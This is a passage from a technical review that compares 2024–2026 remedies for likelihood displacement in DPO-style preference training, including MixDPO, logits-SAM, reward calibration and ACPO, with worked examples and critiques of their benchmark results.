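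Pang and colleagues also swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so that DPO trained on the near-ties and supervised fine-tuning used slightly easier pairs. The length-controlled win rate dropped to 8.7%, below plain DPO. They present this as robustness to wrong ratings because the score is still comparable with other methods. It looks more like fragility, but it suggests that much of MixDPO's benefit comes from keeping near-ties out of DPO. Running supervised fine-tuning on randomly chosen pairs, after DPO without the near-ties, would have shown whether the difficult pairs are especially useful for fine-tuning.

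### A comparison of remedies

In an appendix, Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with several earlier remedies on Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. Such direct comparisons are rare. Cal-DPO is another modified loss from 2024.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.3% | 8.5% |
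| Cal-DPO | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| CHES filtering, 50% of pairs kept | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| CHES filtering, 90% of pairs kept | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

Every remedy except MixDPO did worse than the method it was meant to repair. The three modified losses barely improved on the untrained model, and their raw win rates were lower than its own. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that raising the chosen likelihood does not reliably improve answers to open questions. Razin and colleagues had left open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction-following. Here it did not, and removing more pairs made the result worse.

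The comparison measured only benchmark scores. Pang and colleagues report no chosen log-probabilities for any method, including their own, so readers can't tell which remedies reduced displacement. DPOP and the SFT term may have reduced it as intended and made the answers worse by doing so.

The settings may also have put the older methods at a disadvantage. The paper lists hyperparameters for DPO, SimPO, SelectiveDPO and MixDPO, but not the weights of the added terms. The effect of those weights depends on β. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, an SFT term with α = 1 raises the initial ratio of chosen to rejected weight from 1 to 1.1 if β is 0.1, but to 2 if β is 0.01, the value used for MixDPO. A weight that works well in one set-up can therefore turn training mostly into imitation in another, and imitating UltraFeedback's responses worked worst.

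MixDPO has a clearer advantage in computing time. It uses ratings that were already available, whereas CHES scores had to be computed for the whole dataset. On eight H100 processors, that took 50 minutes, and the training took 40.

### Logits-SAM: taking the gradient somewhere else

Luo and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, change the optimiser and keep the preference pairs and the loss the same. They build on sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a 2021 method for finding weights where the loss stays low at all nearby weights too. Each update first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Where the loss curves sharply, this gradient differs from the one at the original weights, so the update accounts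 for the curvature.

Ordinary SAM needs two full passes through the model for each update. It nearly doubles the training time, and for Pythia-2.8B it ran out of memory on A100 processors even with a single pair per batch. Logits-SAM perturbs only the output layer, which holds 4.6% of the trainable weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. With W for that layer's weights, one step goes as follows:

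1. Run the model on the batch and keep the hidden embeddings.
2. Compute the gradient g of the DPO loss with respect to W.
3. Set the perturbation to e = ρ g / ‖g‖.
4. Recompute the logits from the same hidden embeddings with W + e, and compute the loss again.
5. Backpropagate this second loss and update all the model's weights, starting from the unperturbed W.

The layers below the output layer only need to run once, because the hidden embeddings they produce don't depend on W. Training took 2 to 3% longer and used almost no extra memory.

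### The curvature account

Luo and colleagues justify the method with an explanation of the squeezing effect. Like Ren and Sutherland, they study a single token choice with a fixed hidden embedding h. The error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a target that gives all the probability to the token in question. How quickly the error changes as the logits move depends on the curvature matrix

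H = diag(p) − p pᵀ,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the error shrinks or grows independently, to a first approximation. If λ is the curvature in one of these directions, a step that raises the token's probability multiplies the error there by 1 − η‖h‖²λ. A step that pushes a rejected token down has the opposite sign and multiplies it by

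1 + η‖h‖²λ.

Some growth is intended, because training is meant to move the model away from the rejected token. But the growth is fastest where λ is largest, and those directions mostly involve tokens that already have high probability. In this account, that is why the most probable token gains probability while the others, including the chosen token, lose it.

With SAM, and the sign of ρ chosen to match the sign of the step, the factor becomes

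1 + η‖h‖²(λ − ρ̃λ²), with ρ̃ = ρ‖h‖ / ‖error‖.

The correction contains λ squared, so it acts mainly in the high-curvature directions. If ρ̃ is 1, SAM reduces the growth by 50% where λ is 0.5 but by only 5% where λ is 0.05. In code that negates the objective for rejected responses, a positive ρ has the right effect on both parts of the DPO update.

The next table applies the formula to the earlier squeezing example, with a step against the rejected token alone.

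| Token | Before | Ordinary step | Step with SAM, ρ̃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest other token | 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.876 |
| Chosen | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| Another token | 0.09 | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

SAM weakens the squeeze but does not remove it. Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the most likely other token always gains less with SAM than without it. They also prove that SAM makes the rejected token fall more slowly and, in a step that raises the chosen token, makes the chosen token rise faster. This second result assumes that the rejected or chosen token and its strongest competitor hold almost all the probability. The inequality behind that assumption requires all other tokens together to have less than 1%, so the result does not cover the case in the table.

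### Is the correction large enough to matter?

The table uses ρ̃ = 1 to make the effect visible, but the experiments used much smaller perturbations. For DPO, Luo and colleagues chose ρ = 0.0001 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.00001 on Mistral-7B. A perturbation of length ρ can move the logits at any position by at most ρ‖h‖. If ‖h‖ is 100, this limit is 0.01 for Pythia and 0.001 for Mistral. With Pythia's ρ, ρ̃ in the table's example would be about 0.008, and the chosen token would end at 0.055 with or without SAM.

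So either very small corrections add up over thousands of steps, or the improvements have another cause. Razin and colleagues' objection to the earlier analysis of squeezing also applies, because this account keeps h fixed.

The evidence on chosen probabilities comes from three small set-ups. In a toy problem with three classes, lowering the probability of one class raised only that of the most likely class. SAM with the matching sign suppressed this effect, while the opposite sign made it worse. Luo and colleagues also tracked response probabilities while training GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a set of human judgements on answers to questions, and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. In both runs, as the theory predicts, SAM made the chosen responses more likely, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. The third result matters because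 most papers on remedies never check where the probability goes. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on Mistral-7B, their largest model.

### Gains over DPO and two of its relatives

Luo and colleagues added logits-SAM to DPO, CPO and SLiC-HF and kept all other settings the same, which isolates its effect well. The table gives win rates in per cent, without and with logits-SAM. On HH and TL;DR, GPT-5-mini judged Pythia-2.8B's answers against the dataset's chosen responses. The last two columns are for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback.

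| Method | HH | TL;DR | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.4 → 60.5 | 34.8 → 36.6 | 13.1 → 13.9 | 19.0 → 23.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 54.7 → 62.2 | 31.4 → 32.8 | 8.9 → 10.6 | 19.1 → 21.1 |
| CPO | 58.2 → 59.9 | 39.4 → 45.4 | 9.0 → 13.3 | 19.2 → 21.4 |

Counting the other reported measures, logits-SAM improved all 24 scores. The results have no error bars, and each method used the best of three values of ρ. The choice of ρ affects the results. On TL;DR, DPO's win rate against the chosen responses was 34.0% with ρ = 0.00001 and 29.9% with ρ = 0.001, both lower than without SAM.

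Reduced displacement probably doesn't explain these gains. SLiC-HF and CPO already contain an SFT term that counters displacement, so they should have had less to gain than DPO. But CPO's length-controlled win rate rose by more than four points, while DPO's rose by less than one.

Better generalisation is a plausible alternative explanation. On Mistral-7B, logits-SAM reached about the same training loss as the ordinary optimiser but a lower loss on held-out pairs. The total curvature of the loss was also 11% lower at the end of training, and many researchers believe that flatter solutions carry over better to new data, whatever the training task. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes another sharpness-aware method for preference training on these grounds, because sharp solutions can amplify small amounts of noise in the preference data.

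### Refusals, with and without the similar pairs

The most informative experiment repeats Razin and colleagues' safety test on Gemma-2B-IT. It also independently tests their data filter, which removed the half of the preference pairs with the highest CHES scores.

| Training | Refusal rate, training prompts | Refusal rate, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
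| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO after CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

DPO again made the model refuse less, though the drop on the training prompts was under 4 points, compared with almost 26 in the original experiment. Logits-SAM reversed the drop. On the held-out prompts, the difference was only three refusals (46 versus 49 out of 65). Filtering alone did better than logits-SAM alone.

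Logits-SAM has no mechanism that singles out pairs with overlapping gradients. It trains on them in the usual order and with nearly the same weights on the two responses. It also does not seem to repair the damage they do, because it should then have helped most while they were still in the data. It raised the refusal rate by about 4.5 points on the full data and by about 9 after filtering had removed the most similar pairs.

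## Spring 2026: rebalancing the chosen and rejected updates

Logits-SAM left the weights on the chosen and rejected gradients nearly unchanged. Two methods from spring 2026 adjust those weights during training. Reward calibration, from April, rescales both so that neither gradient dominates the update. ACPO, from March, reduces only the weight on the rejected gradient.

### One decomposition for many losses

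Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, developed reward calibration. (They are not the group behind ComPO.) They start from the chain rule. If a loss depends on a pair only through its two log-probabilities, every training step moves the parameters in the direction

d_w g+ − d_l g−.

Here d_w is the rate at which the loss falls as ln π(y+|x) rises, and d_l is the rate at which it rises as ln π(y−|x) rises. The model and the pair determine the gradients, so the choice of loss affects only these two numbers. Yuan and colleagues had analysed margin-based losses in this way. Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to losses that have one term for the chosen response and another for the rejected one:

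L = ℓ₁(ln t+) + ℓ₂(ln t−),

where t+ and t− are again the ratios of the responses' probabilities to their values under the reference model.

KTO has this form because it learns from single responses labelled good or bad, which need not come in pairs. DDRO (direct density ratio optimization) uses the same kind of data. DIL is a family of three losses derived from imitation learning. DDRO and DIL both draw on density ratio estimation, which uses samples from two distributions to estimate how much more likely something is under one than under the other.

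The table lists the weights. D is ln t+ − ln t−, M is the margin, and s is the factor that both SimPO weights share. The last column gives d_w/d_l when both log-probabilities have fallen 3 below their reference values.

| Loss | Chosen weight d_w | Rejected weight d_l | d_w/d_l after a shared fall of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βD) | βσ(−βD) | 1 |
| IPO | 2(λ − D) | 2(λ − D) | 1 |
| SimPO | sβ/\|y+\| | sβ/\|y−\| | \|y−\|/\|y+\| |
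| CPO | βσ(−βM) + λ | βσ(−βM) | Above 1 |
| SLiC-HF | 1 + λ if M < γ, otherwise λ | 1 if M < γ, otherwise 0 | Above 1 |
| KTO, equal λ | λt+/(1 + t+)² | λt−/(1 + t−)² | 1 |
| DIL-BCE | 1/(1 + t+) | t−/(1 + t−) | 20 |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | t− | 20 |
| DIL-LSIF | t+ | (t−)² | 20 |
| DDRO | 1 | t−/(2 − t−) | 39 |

When the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses fall by the same amount, D doesn't change, so DPO keeps pushing the chosen response up and the rejected one down equally hard. The DIL losses and DDRO respond to the same fall by pushing the chosen response up at least 20 times as hard as they push the rejected one down. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues analyse, KTO has separate terms for the two responses but doesn't make this correction, because its two weights shrink together.

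A drawback of the correction in DIL-UKL and DDRO is that the push against the rejected response almost disappears after its log-probability has fallen by a few units, which is very little for a long response. The chosen weight stays at 1, so training after that is mostly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. DDRO has the further drawback that its rejected weight grows without limit as t− approaches 2, which happens when the rejected response's log-probability rises by just 0.69. A long rejected response that shares text with the chosen one could easily gain that much early in training.

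### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a margin can grow: both responses can gain probability, both can lose it, or the rejected response can lose it while the chosen one does not. They want the last of these, and the one-step formula gives a condition for it. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, assumed positive, and let

R = d_w‖g+‖ / (d_l‖g−‖).

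R compares the sizes of the upward and downward pushes after weighting. Substituting it into the formula gives, for a small step,

Δ ln π(y+|x) ∝ d_l‖g+‖‖g−‖ (R − ρ)

Δ ln π(y−|x) ∝ d_l‖g−‖² (ρR − 1).

The likelihood of the chosen response does not fall if R is at least ρ, and the likelihood of the rejected response does not rise if R is at most 1/ρ. The range from ρ to 1/ρ is the disentanglement band. If ρ is zero or negative, any positive weights have the desired effect.

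Suppose the chosen gradient has norm 1, the rejected gradient has norm 2 and ρ is 0.8. The band then runs from 0.8 to 1.25. In the table, d_w stays at 1 and d_l varies.

| d_l | R | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | +0.52 | +0.4 | +0.12 |

When the chosen and rejected updates have equal weight, as in DPO, both responses lose probability. Halving the weight of the rejected update keeps the chosen response from losing probability, but the margin grows only a third as fast. Reducing the weight further makes the rejected response gain probability too.

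The band narrows as the gradients become more alike. At ρ = 0.8, R can be off by a factor of 1.25 in either direction from 1, but at ρ = 0.99 an error of just over 1% is enough to leave the band. Since R fluctuates from batch to batch, Chen and colleagues aim for the point that is proportionally furthest from both edges. That point is R = 1, where

d_w / d_l = ‖g−‖ / ‖g+‖.

This is the ratio that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, and ComPO's average update points in the same direction. Reward calibration adds a way to reach this ratio with little computation and almost any loss, and tests it on several models.

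### How reward calibration works

At each training step, the method does the following:

1. Compute both log-probabilities, and use the formulas for the loss to get d_w and d_l.
2. Estimate the norms of g+ and g−.
3. Set a = √(r\*/r), where r\* is ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ and r is d_w/d_l.
4. Multiply the chosen weight by a, divide the rejected weight by a, and update the model.

In the example, r\* is 2 and r is 1, so a is 1.41 and the weights become 1.41 and 0.71. The chosen log-probability rises by 0.28 and the rejected one falls by 0.57. To rescale a gradient without changing the value of the loss, the code replaces each log-probability z with az + (1 − a)z and treats the second z as a constant. The two terms still sum to z, but the gradient is a times as large. For the rejected response, 1/a replaces a.

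Exact norms would require a full backward pass for each response, so Chen and colleagues use only the output layer, or the last adapter layers when they train with LoRA or its memory-saving variant QLoRA. On Mistral-7B, the resulting band closely matched the band computed from all trainable parameters. Calibration increased Mistral's average training time by about 3%, from 11 hours to 11 hours 22 minutes. It added no measurable time on Pythia-2.8B and nine minutes, or 18%, on Pythia-410M, where the researchers trained all the weights.

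Single-batch estimates are noisy, so the method uses moving averages of the logarithms of the weights and norms. It also keeps the calibrated ratio within a band based on the current cosine. Chen and colleagues state that this guarantees the ratio lies inside the current batch's band, but their formula centres the limit on the averaged norm ratio, so the ratio may fall outside that band if, for example, the current pair has an unusually long rejected response.

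The length of the moving average had little effect on results. With DPO on Pythia-2.8B, the average benchmark score was 28.85 with a momentum of 0.5, which covers a few recent updates, and 28.86 with 0.999, which covers about a thousand. The uncalibrated score was 26.91. Because DPO's two weights are always equal, the slower setting amounts to one rejected weight that changes gradually during training, much like DPO-Shift with a factor chosen by measurement. The benchmark gain evidently does not depend on fitting the weights to each pair.

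### What happened to the likelihoods

Chen and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback for one epoch: Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without calibration, DPO and IPO often fell below the band on the Pythia models, and the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. CPO tended towards the upper edge of the band or beyond it, and both responses gained probability. DIL-BCE stayed near the centre, with a stable chosen response. On Pythia-2.8B, DDRO was outside the band for much of the run, which confirms that a loss with separate terms can still have badly balanced weights.

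With calibration, the ratio stayed in the band for more of the training, and the chosen log-probability usually held steady or rose slightly while the rejected log-probability fell. This pattern appeared with several losses and at several model sizes, which is good evidence that the method reduces displacement. The effect was small on Qwen2.5-7B, where training was already fairly stable. Training lasted only one epoch, so if the curves record each batch before the model updates on it, they describe pairs that the model had not yet seen.

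The band does not predict every step. With calibrated CPO on Mistral-7B, both responses lost probability for short periods even though the ratio was mostly inside the band. The formula assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient and carries over part of earlier updates. The actual step can therefore point in a different direction from d_w g+ − d_l g−.

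### Benchmark gains, and two suspicious baselines

The table gives average benchmark scores without and with calibration. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning and science questions, plus mathematics for the two larger models. TI-DPO is a version of DPO that weights tokens by importance.

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
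| SimPO | 26.54 → 28.84 | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
| TI-DPO | 27.13 → 28.44 | 36.20 → 36.20 | 45.07 → 45.18 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | 27.36 → 28.78 | 36.23 → 36.38 | 45.12 → 45.35 |
| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral probably doesn't reflect a real improvement in training. The uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.70% on ARC-Challenge, which is worse than guessing among four answers, and 11.66% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Yet it solved 37.60% of GSM8K problems, slightly more than the baseline's 36.69%. Training would be unlikely to destroy a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but leave its arithmetic intact. The uncalibrated DDRO model also had the same scores as the uncalibrated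 DPO model, to two decimal places, on ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Pro and a third test, which suggests a fault in how those tests ran. After two epochs, uncalibrated DPO averaged 36.84, and calibration raised that by only 0.09.

DDRO's failure on Mistral looks more genuine, because the model solved none of the problems on either math test. A rejected response whose probability approached twice its reference value could have caused the failure, but Chen and colleagues don't give a reason.

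The other Mistral scores provide little evidence either way. All the calibrated models are within about 0.3 points of the baseline's 36.13, so preference training hardly affected these abilities. Both runs trained only adapters, but the learning rate for Mistral was more than 300 times lower than for Pythia-2.8B, so Mistral may have changed very little.

Pythia-2.8B provides the better test. Calibration raised the average score by 0.25 to 2.30 points for eight of nine losses, including IPO and DIL-UKL. DDRO, which had the best uncalibrated score, fell by 1.35 points. The losses with the lowest scores gained the most. Standard errors on single benchmarks were as high as three points, so the consistency across losses is more convincing than any one gain.

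Some evidence suggests that calibration also improves answers to open questions. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO beat the uncalibrated version in 70.56% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, and the result with GPT-4 Turbo was nearly the same. For DIL-BCE, whose likelihoods were already stable, the figure was 51.43%. This fits the theory, because calibration helped most where the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses had been falling together. But DPO may have been training too aggressively at that learning rate, in which case a lower rate or a larger β might have helped as much.

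### ACPO: a changing penalty for vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes describe objects that are not there. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that displacement makes this worse. In their account, correct and incorrect descriptions of an image share many words, so training against the incorrect one also lowers the probability of words that the image supports. That probability then moves to phrases that are common in text generally.

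ACPO multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor α̂:

The loss is L = −ln σ( r(y+) − α̂ r(y−) ), where α̂ = ( r(y+) − τ ) / r(y−) and τ = δ( |y+| + |y−| ).

ACPO treats α̂ as a constant when computing the gradient and clips it to between 0.3 and 0.95. The target τ grows with the combined length of the responses. Since d_l is α̂ times d_w, ACPO is a version of DPO-Shift whose factor changes during training. Huang and colleagues intend α̂ to stay high until the margin reaches τ and then decline, so that training stops lowering the likelihood of the rejected response.

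They set δ to 0.1 and interpret this as making each token about 10% more likely. But the reward already includes β, which is also 0.1, so the target in log-probability is ten times δ. For two responses of 100 tokens each, τ is 20. The table shows how the loss treats such a pair at different rewards. The step size scales both weights and equals σ of minus the expression inside the loss.

| r(y+) | r(y−) | α̂ after clipping | Step size |
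|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| +10 | −20 | 0.50 | 0.000000002 |

In the last row, the pair has passed its target and α̂ has dropped to 0.5 as planned. But whenever α̂ is between its limits, the expression inside σ equals τ, and with τ = 20 the whole step is practically zero. The reduced factor therefore has no effect on long responses. In the middle row, ACPO behaves like DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95. The two methods differ most in the first row, where the rejected response has become more likely than under the reference model and gets the weakest push. Huang and colleagues mainly analyze negative rejected rewards and do not discuss this case. They compute the factor per batch, so the figures are exact only for a batch of one pair.

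Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3-14B-Instruct on about 320,000 private preference pairs. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose early and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. Under ACPO, the chosen reward ended near +10 and the rejected reward near −20. DPO-Shift gained about half as much chosen reward as ACPO.

Huang and colleagues describe DPO's decline as likelihood displacement, but the decline reversed only part of an earlier gain. With β = 0.1, a reward of +2 means that the chosen responses' log-probability was still about 20 higher than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the end of training with the start, and by that definition none occurred on average.

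Some of ACPO's additional gain may also come from imitation rather than preference learning. For some pairs, the researchers created the rejected response by truncating the chosen one and having the model continue it, so both responses begin with the same text. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected gradients on that shared text cancel. If the rejected gradient has a smaller weight, they cancel only partly, and the model learns to imitate the shared text.

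POPE tests for hallucination by asking whether particular objects are in an image. The table includes β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch.

| Method | POPE, 14B model | POPE, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| β-DPO | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| DPO-Shift, 0.95 | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

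DPO made both models hallucinate more, but ACPO did not. ACPO improved on the untrained models by less than one point, and on the 14B model it beat DPO-Shift by only 0.22 points. The significance tests compare ACPO only with DPO. The gain was larger on MM-IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about images. The 14B model scored 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO.

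These results support the claim that a smaller push against rejected responses helps vision-language models, but they don't establish that preserving the chosen likelihood is the reason. IPO barely changed the chosen reward and still scored above DPO on the 14B model. Huang and colleagues also had Gemini compare answers using the dataset's chosen response as the standard, which favours methods that keep the chosen responses likely, as in the DPO-Shift evaluation.

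### A related remedy for video models

*Beyond Reward Margin* (Xu, Kai and colleagues, 2025) had already applied a changing penalty in November 2025 to video diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video in many small steps. The loss therefore uses the probability of a denoising step instead of a token. The method, PG-DPO, scales down the rejected reward when the two videos have similar rewards and shifts towards raising the chosen video's likelihood when the margin is large. The second part is close to a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, since subtracting a fixed reference value does not change the gradient. In the paper's plots for the VideoCrafter2 model, both likelihoods fall under an earlier method, VideoDPO, while the chosen one rises steadily under PG-DPO. PG-DPO also scored higher than VideoDPO and SFT on every reported measure for two models. Some of those measures come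 from VideoAlign, the scoring model used to pick the chosen and rejected videos, but independent measures of image quality also improved.

PG-DPO's formulas do not quite match the explanation given for them. Both switches depend on the margin divided by the rejected reward, so they reverse direction when that reward is negative, as it usually becomes during training. On a clearly separated pair, PG-DPO would then give the rejected video almost no weight and keep the ordinary preference loss, instead of switching to the term for the chosen video. Xu and colleagues' results therefore support weakening the rejected update more than they support the explanation of when to do it.

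### Gates and masks: later changes to the rejected update

*Gradient-Gated DPO*, from May 2026, also reduces the rejected response's contribution according to the pair's current probabilities. It places its gate inside the margin, so the loss takes longer to level off and the chosen response keeps receiving a useful push. This rebalances the update without making the downward push on the rejected response smaller in absolute terms. Suppose the chosen reward is 0, the rejected reward is −5, and the gate multiplies the rejected reward by 0.2. DPO would give both responses a weight of 0.007β. With the gate held constant in the gradient, the chosen weight becomes 0.27β and the rejected weight 0.054β. The chosen response now has five times the weight of the rejected one, but the push against the rejected response is about eight times stronger than under DPO.

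Reweighting the chosen and rejected updates cannot help much when their gradients are nearly parallel. Yuan and colleagues had suggested changing the gradients instead, by leaving some tokens out. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps DPO's loss and reference model but changes which tokens count towards the margin. It builds on SparsePO, which learns a mask over tokens, and selective preference optimization, which uses a model already trained with DPO to choose tokens. Very common words are likely to appear in both responses, so masking them could reduce the overlap between the gradients. Two refusals would still overlap in meaning, however, because that overlap does not depend on common words.

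### What balancing a single pair leaves open

The disentanglement band concerns only the chosen and rejected responses, but a training step changes the probability of every response. In the earlier example, let the chosen gradient be (1, 0) and the rejected gradient (1.6, 1.2), which gives the same norms and cosine. With d_w = 1 and d_l = 0.5, the step is (0.2, −0.6). If a response outside the pair has gradient (0, −1), its log-probability rises by 0.6, three times as much as the chosen response's. The unlabelled response therefore gains the most even though R is exactly 1, and it might be a good answer or a harmful one.

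The simplified example from the safety experiment had one coordinate for refusing and one for wording. The chosen refusal had gradient (3, 1), and the rejected, more emphatic refusal had gradient (3.5, 2). DPO moved the model slightly away from refusing. If both gradients are rescaled to length one, the step becomes (0.08, −0.18), which points slightly towards refusing but mostly changes the wording. For a refusal paired with a compliant answer, the balanced step is (1.82, −0.18), over 20 times as far towards refusing. Calibration can therefore prevent the harm from a pair of similar refusals, but such a pair still teaches the model little about safety. Chen and colleagues did not measure refusal rates, so it is unknown whether calibration would match CHES filtering in that experiment.

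Correcting labels does not solve this problem either. SafeDPO, an earlier method described in the safety-training paper *Suan* (2026), swaps the two responses when the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. It leaves a pair of refusals unchanged, so the difference between their gradients, to which *Suan* attributes displacement, also stays the same.

Constraining the pair's total probability more directly addresses where displaced probability goes. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes displacement to the implicit reward's failure to account for responses outside the dataset, and adds a term meant to conserve the pair's combined probability. In the three-category example from the start, the chosen and rejected responses had a combined probability of 0.70. The total was 0.75 for the intended model and 0.25 for the displaced one, so such a term would clearly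 distinguish two models that have the same DPO loss. However, it also limits how much probability can move to good answers outside the pair. If Shi and colleagues are right that some displacement makes answers more varied and better, a strict version could lose part of that benefit.

Updates from other pairs can also undo the protection. For example, the step (0.2, −0.6) lowers the log-probability of any chosen response elsewhere in the dataset whose gradient is (0, 1), and this drop is larger than the gain for the current pair's chosen response. Balancing each pair separately cannot prevent this, because the balance depends only on that pair's gradients.

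*GAW-PO* (October 2026) weights each token in the rejected response using two scores. These are the inner products of the token's gradient with the chosen gradient of the same pair and with the average chosen gradient of the dataset. A large positive score means that lowering the token's likelihood would also lower the likelihood of chosen responses, either in that pair or across the dataset.

Averaging the chosen gradients across a dataset can hide conflicts between them. If half point one way and half the opposite way, the average is zero, so a token that harms one half gets a score of zero. One version of *GAW-PO* therefore groups the chosen gradients into clusters and uses the highest score from any cluster or from the pair itself. With K clusters, this takes K + 1 directional passes instead of two, but it doesn't need to store a separate gradient for each token.
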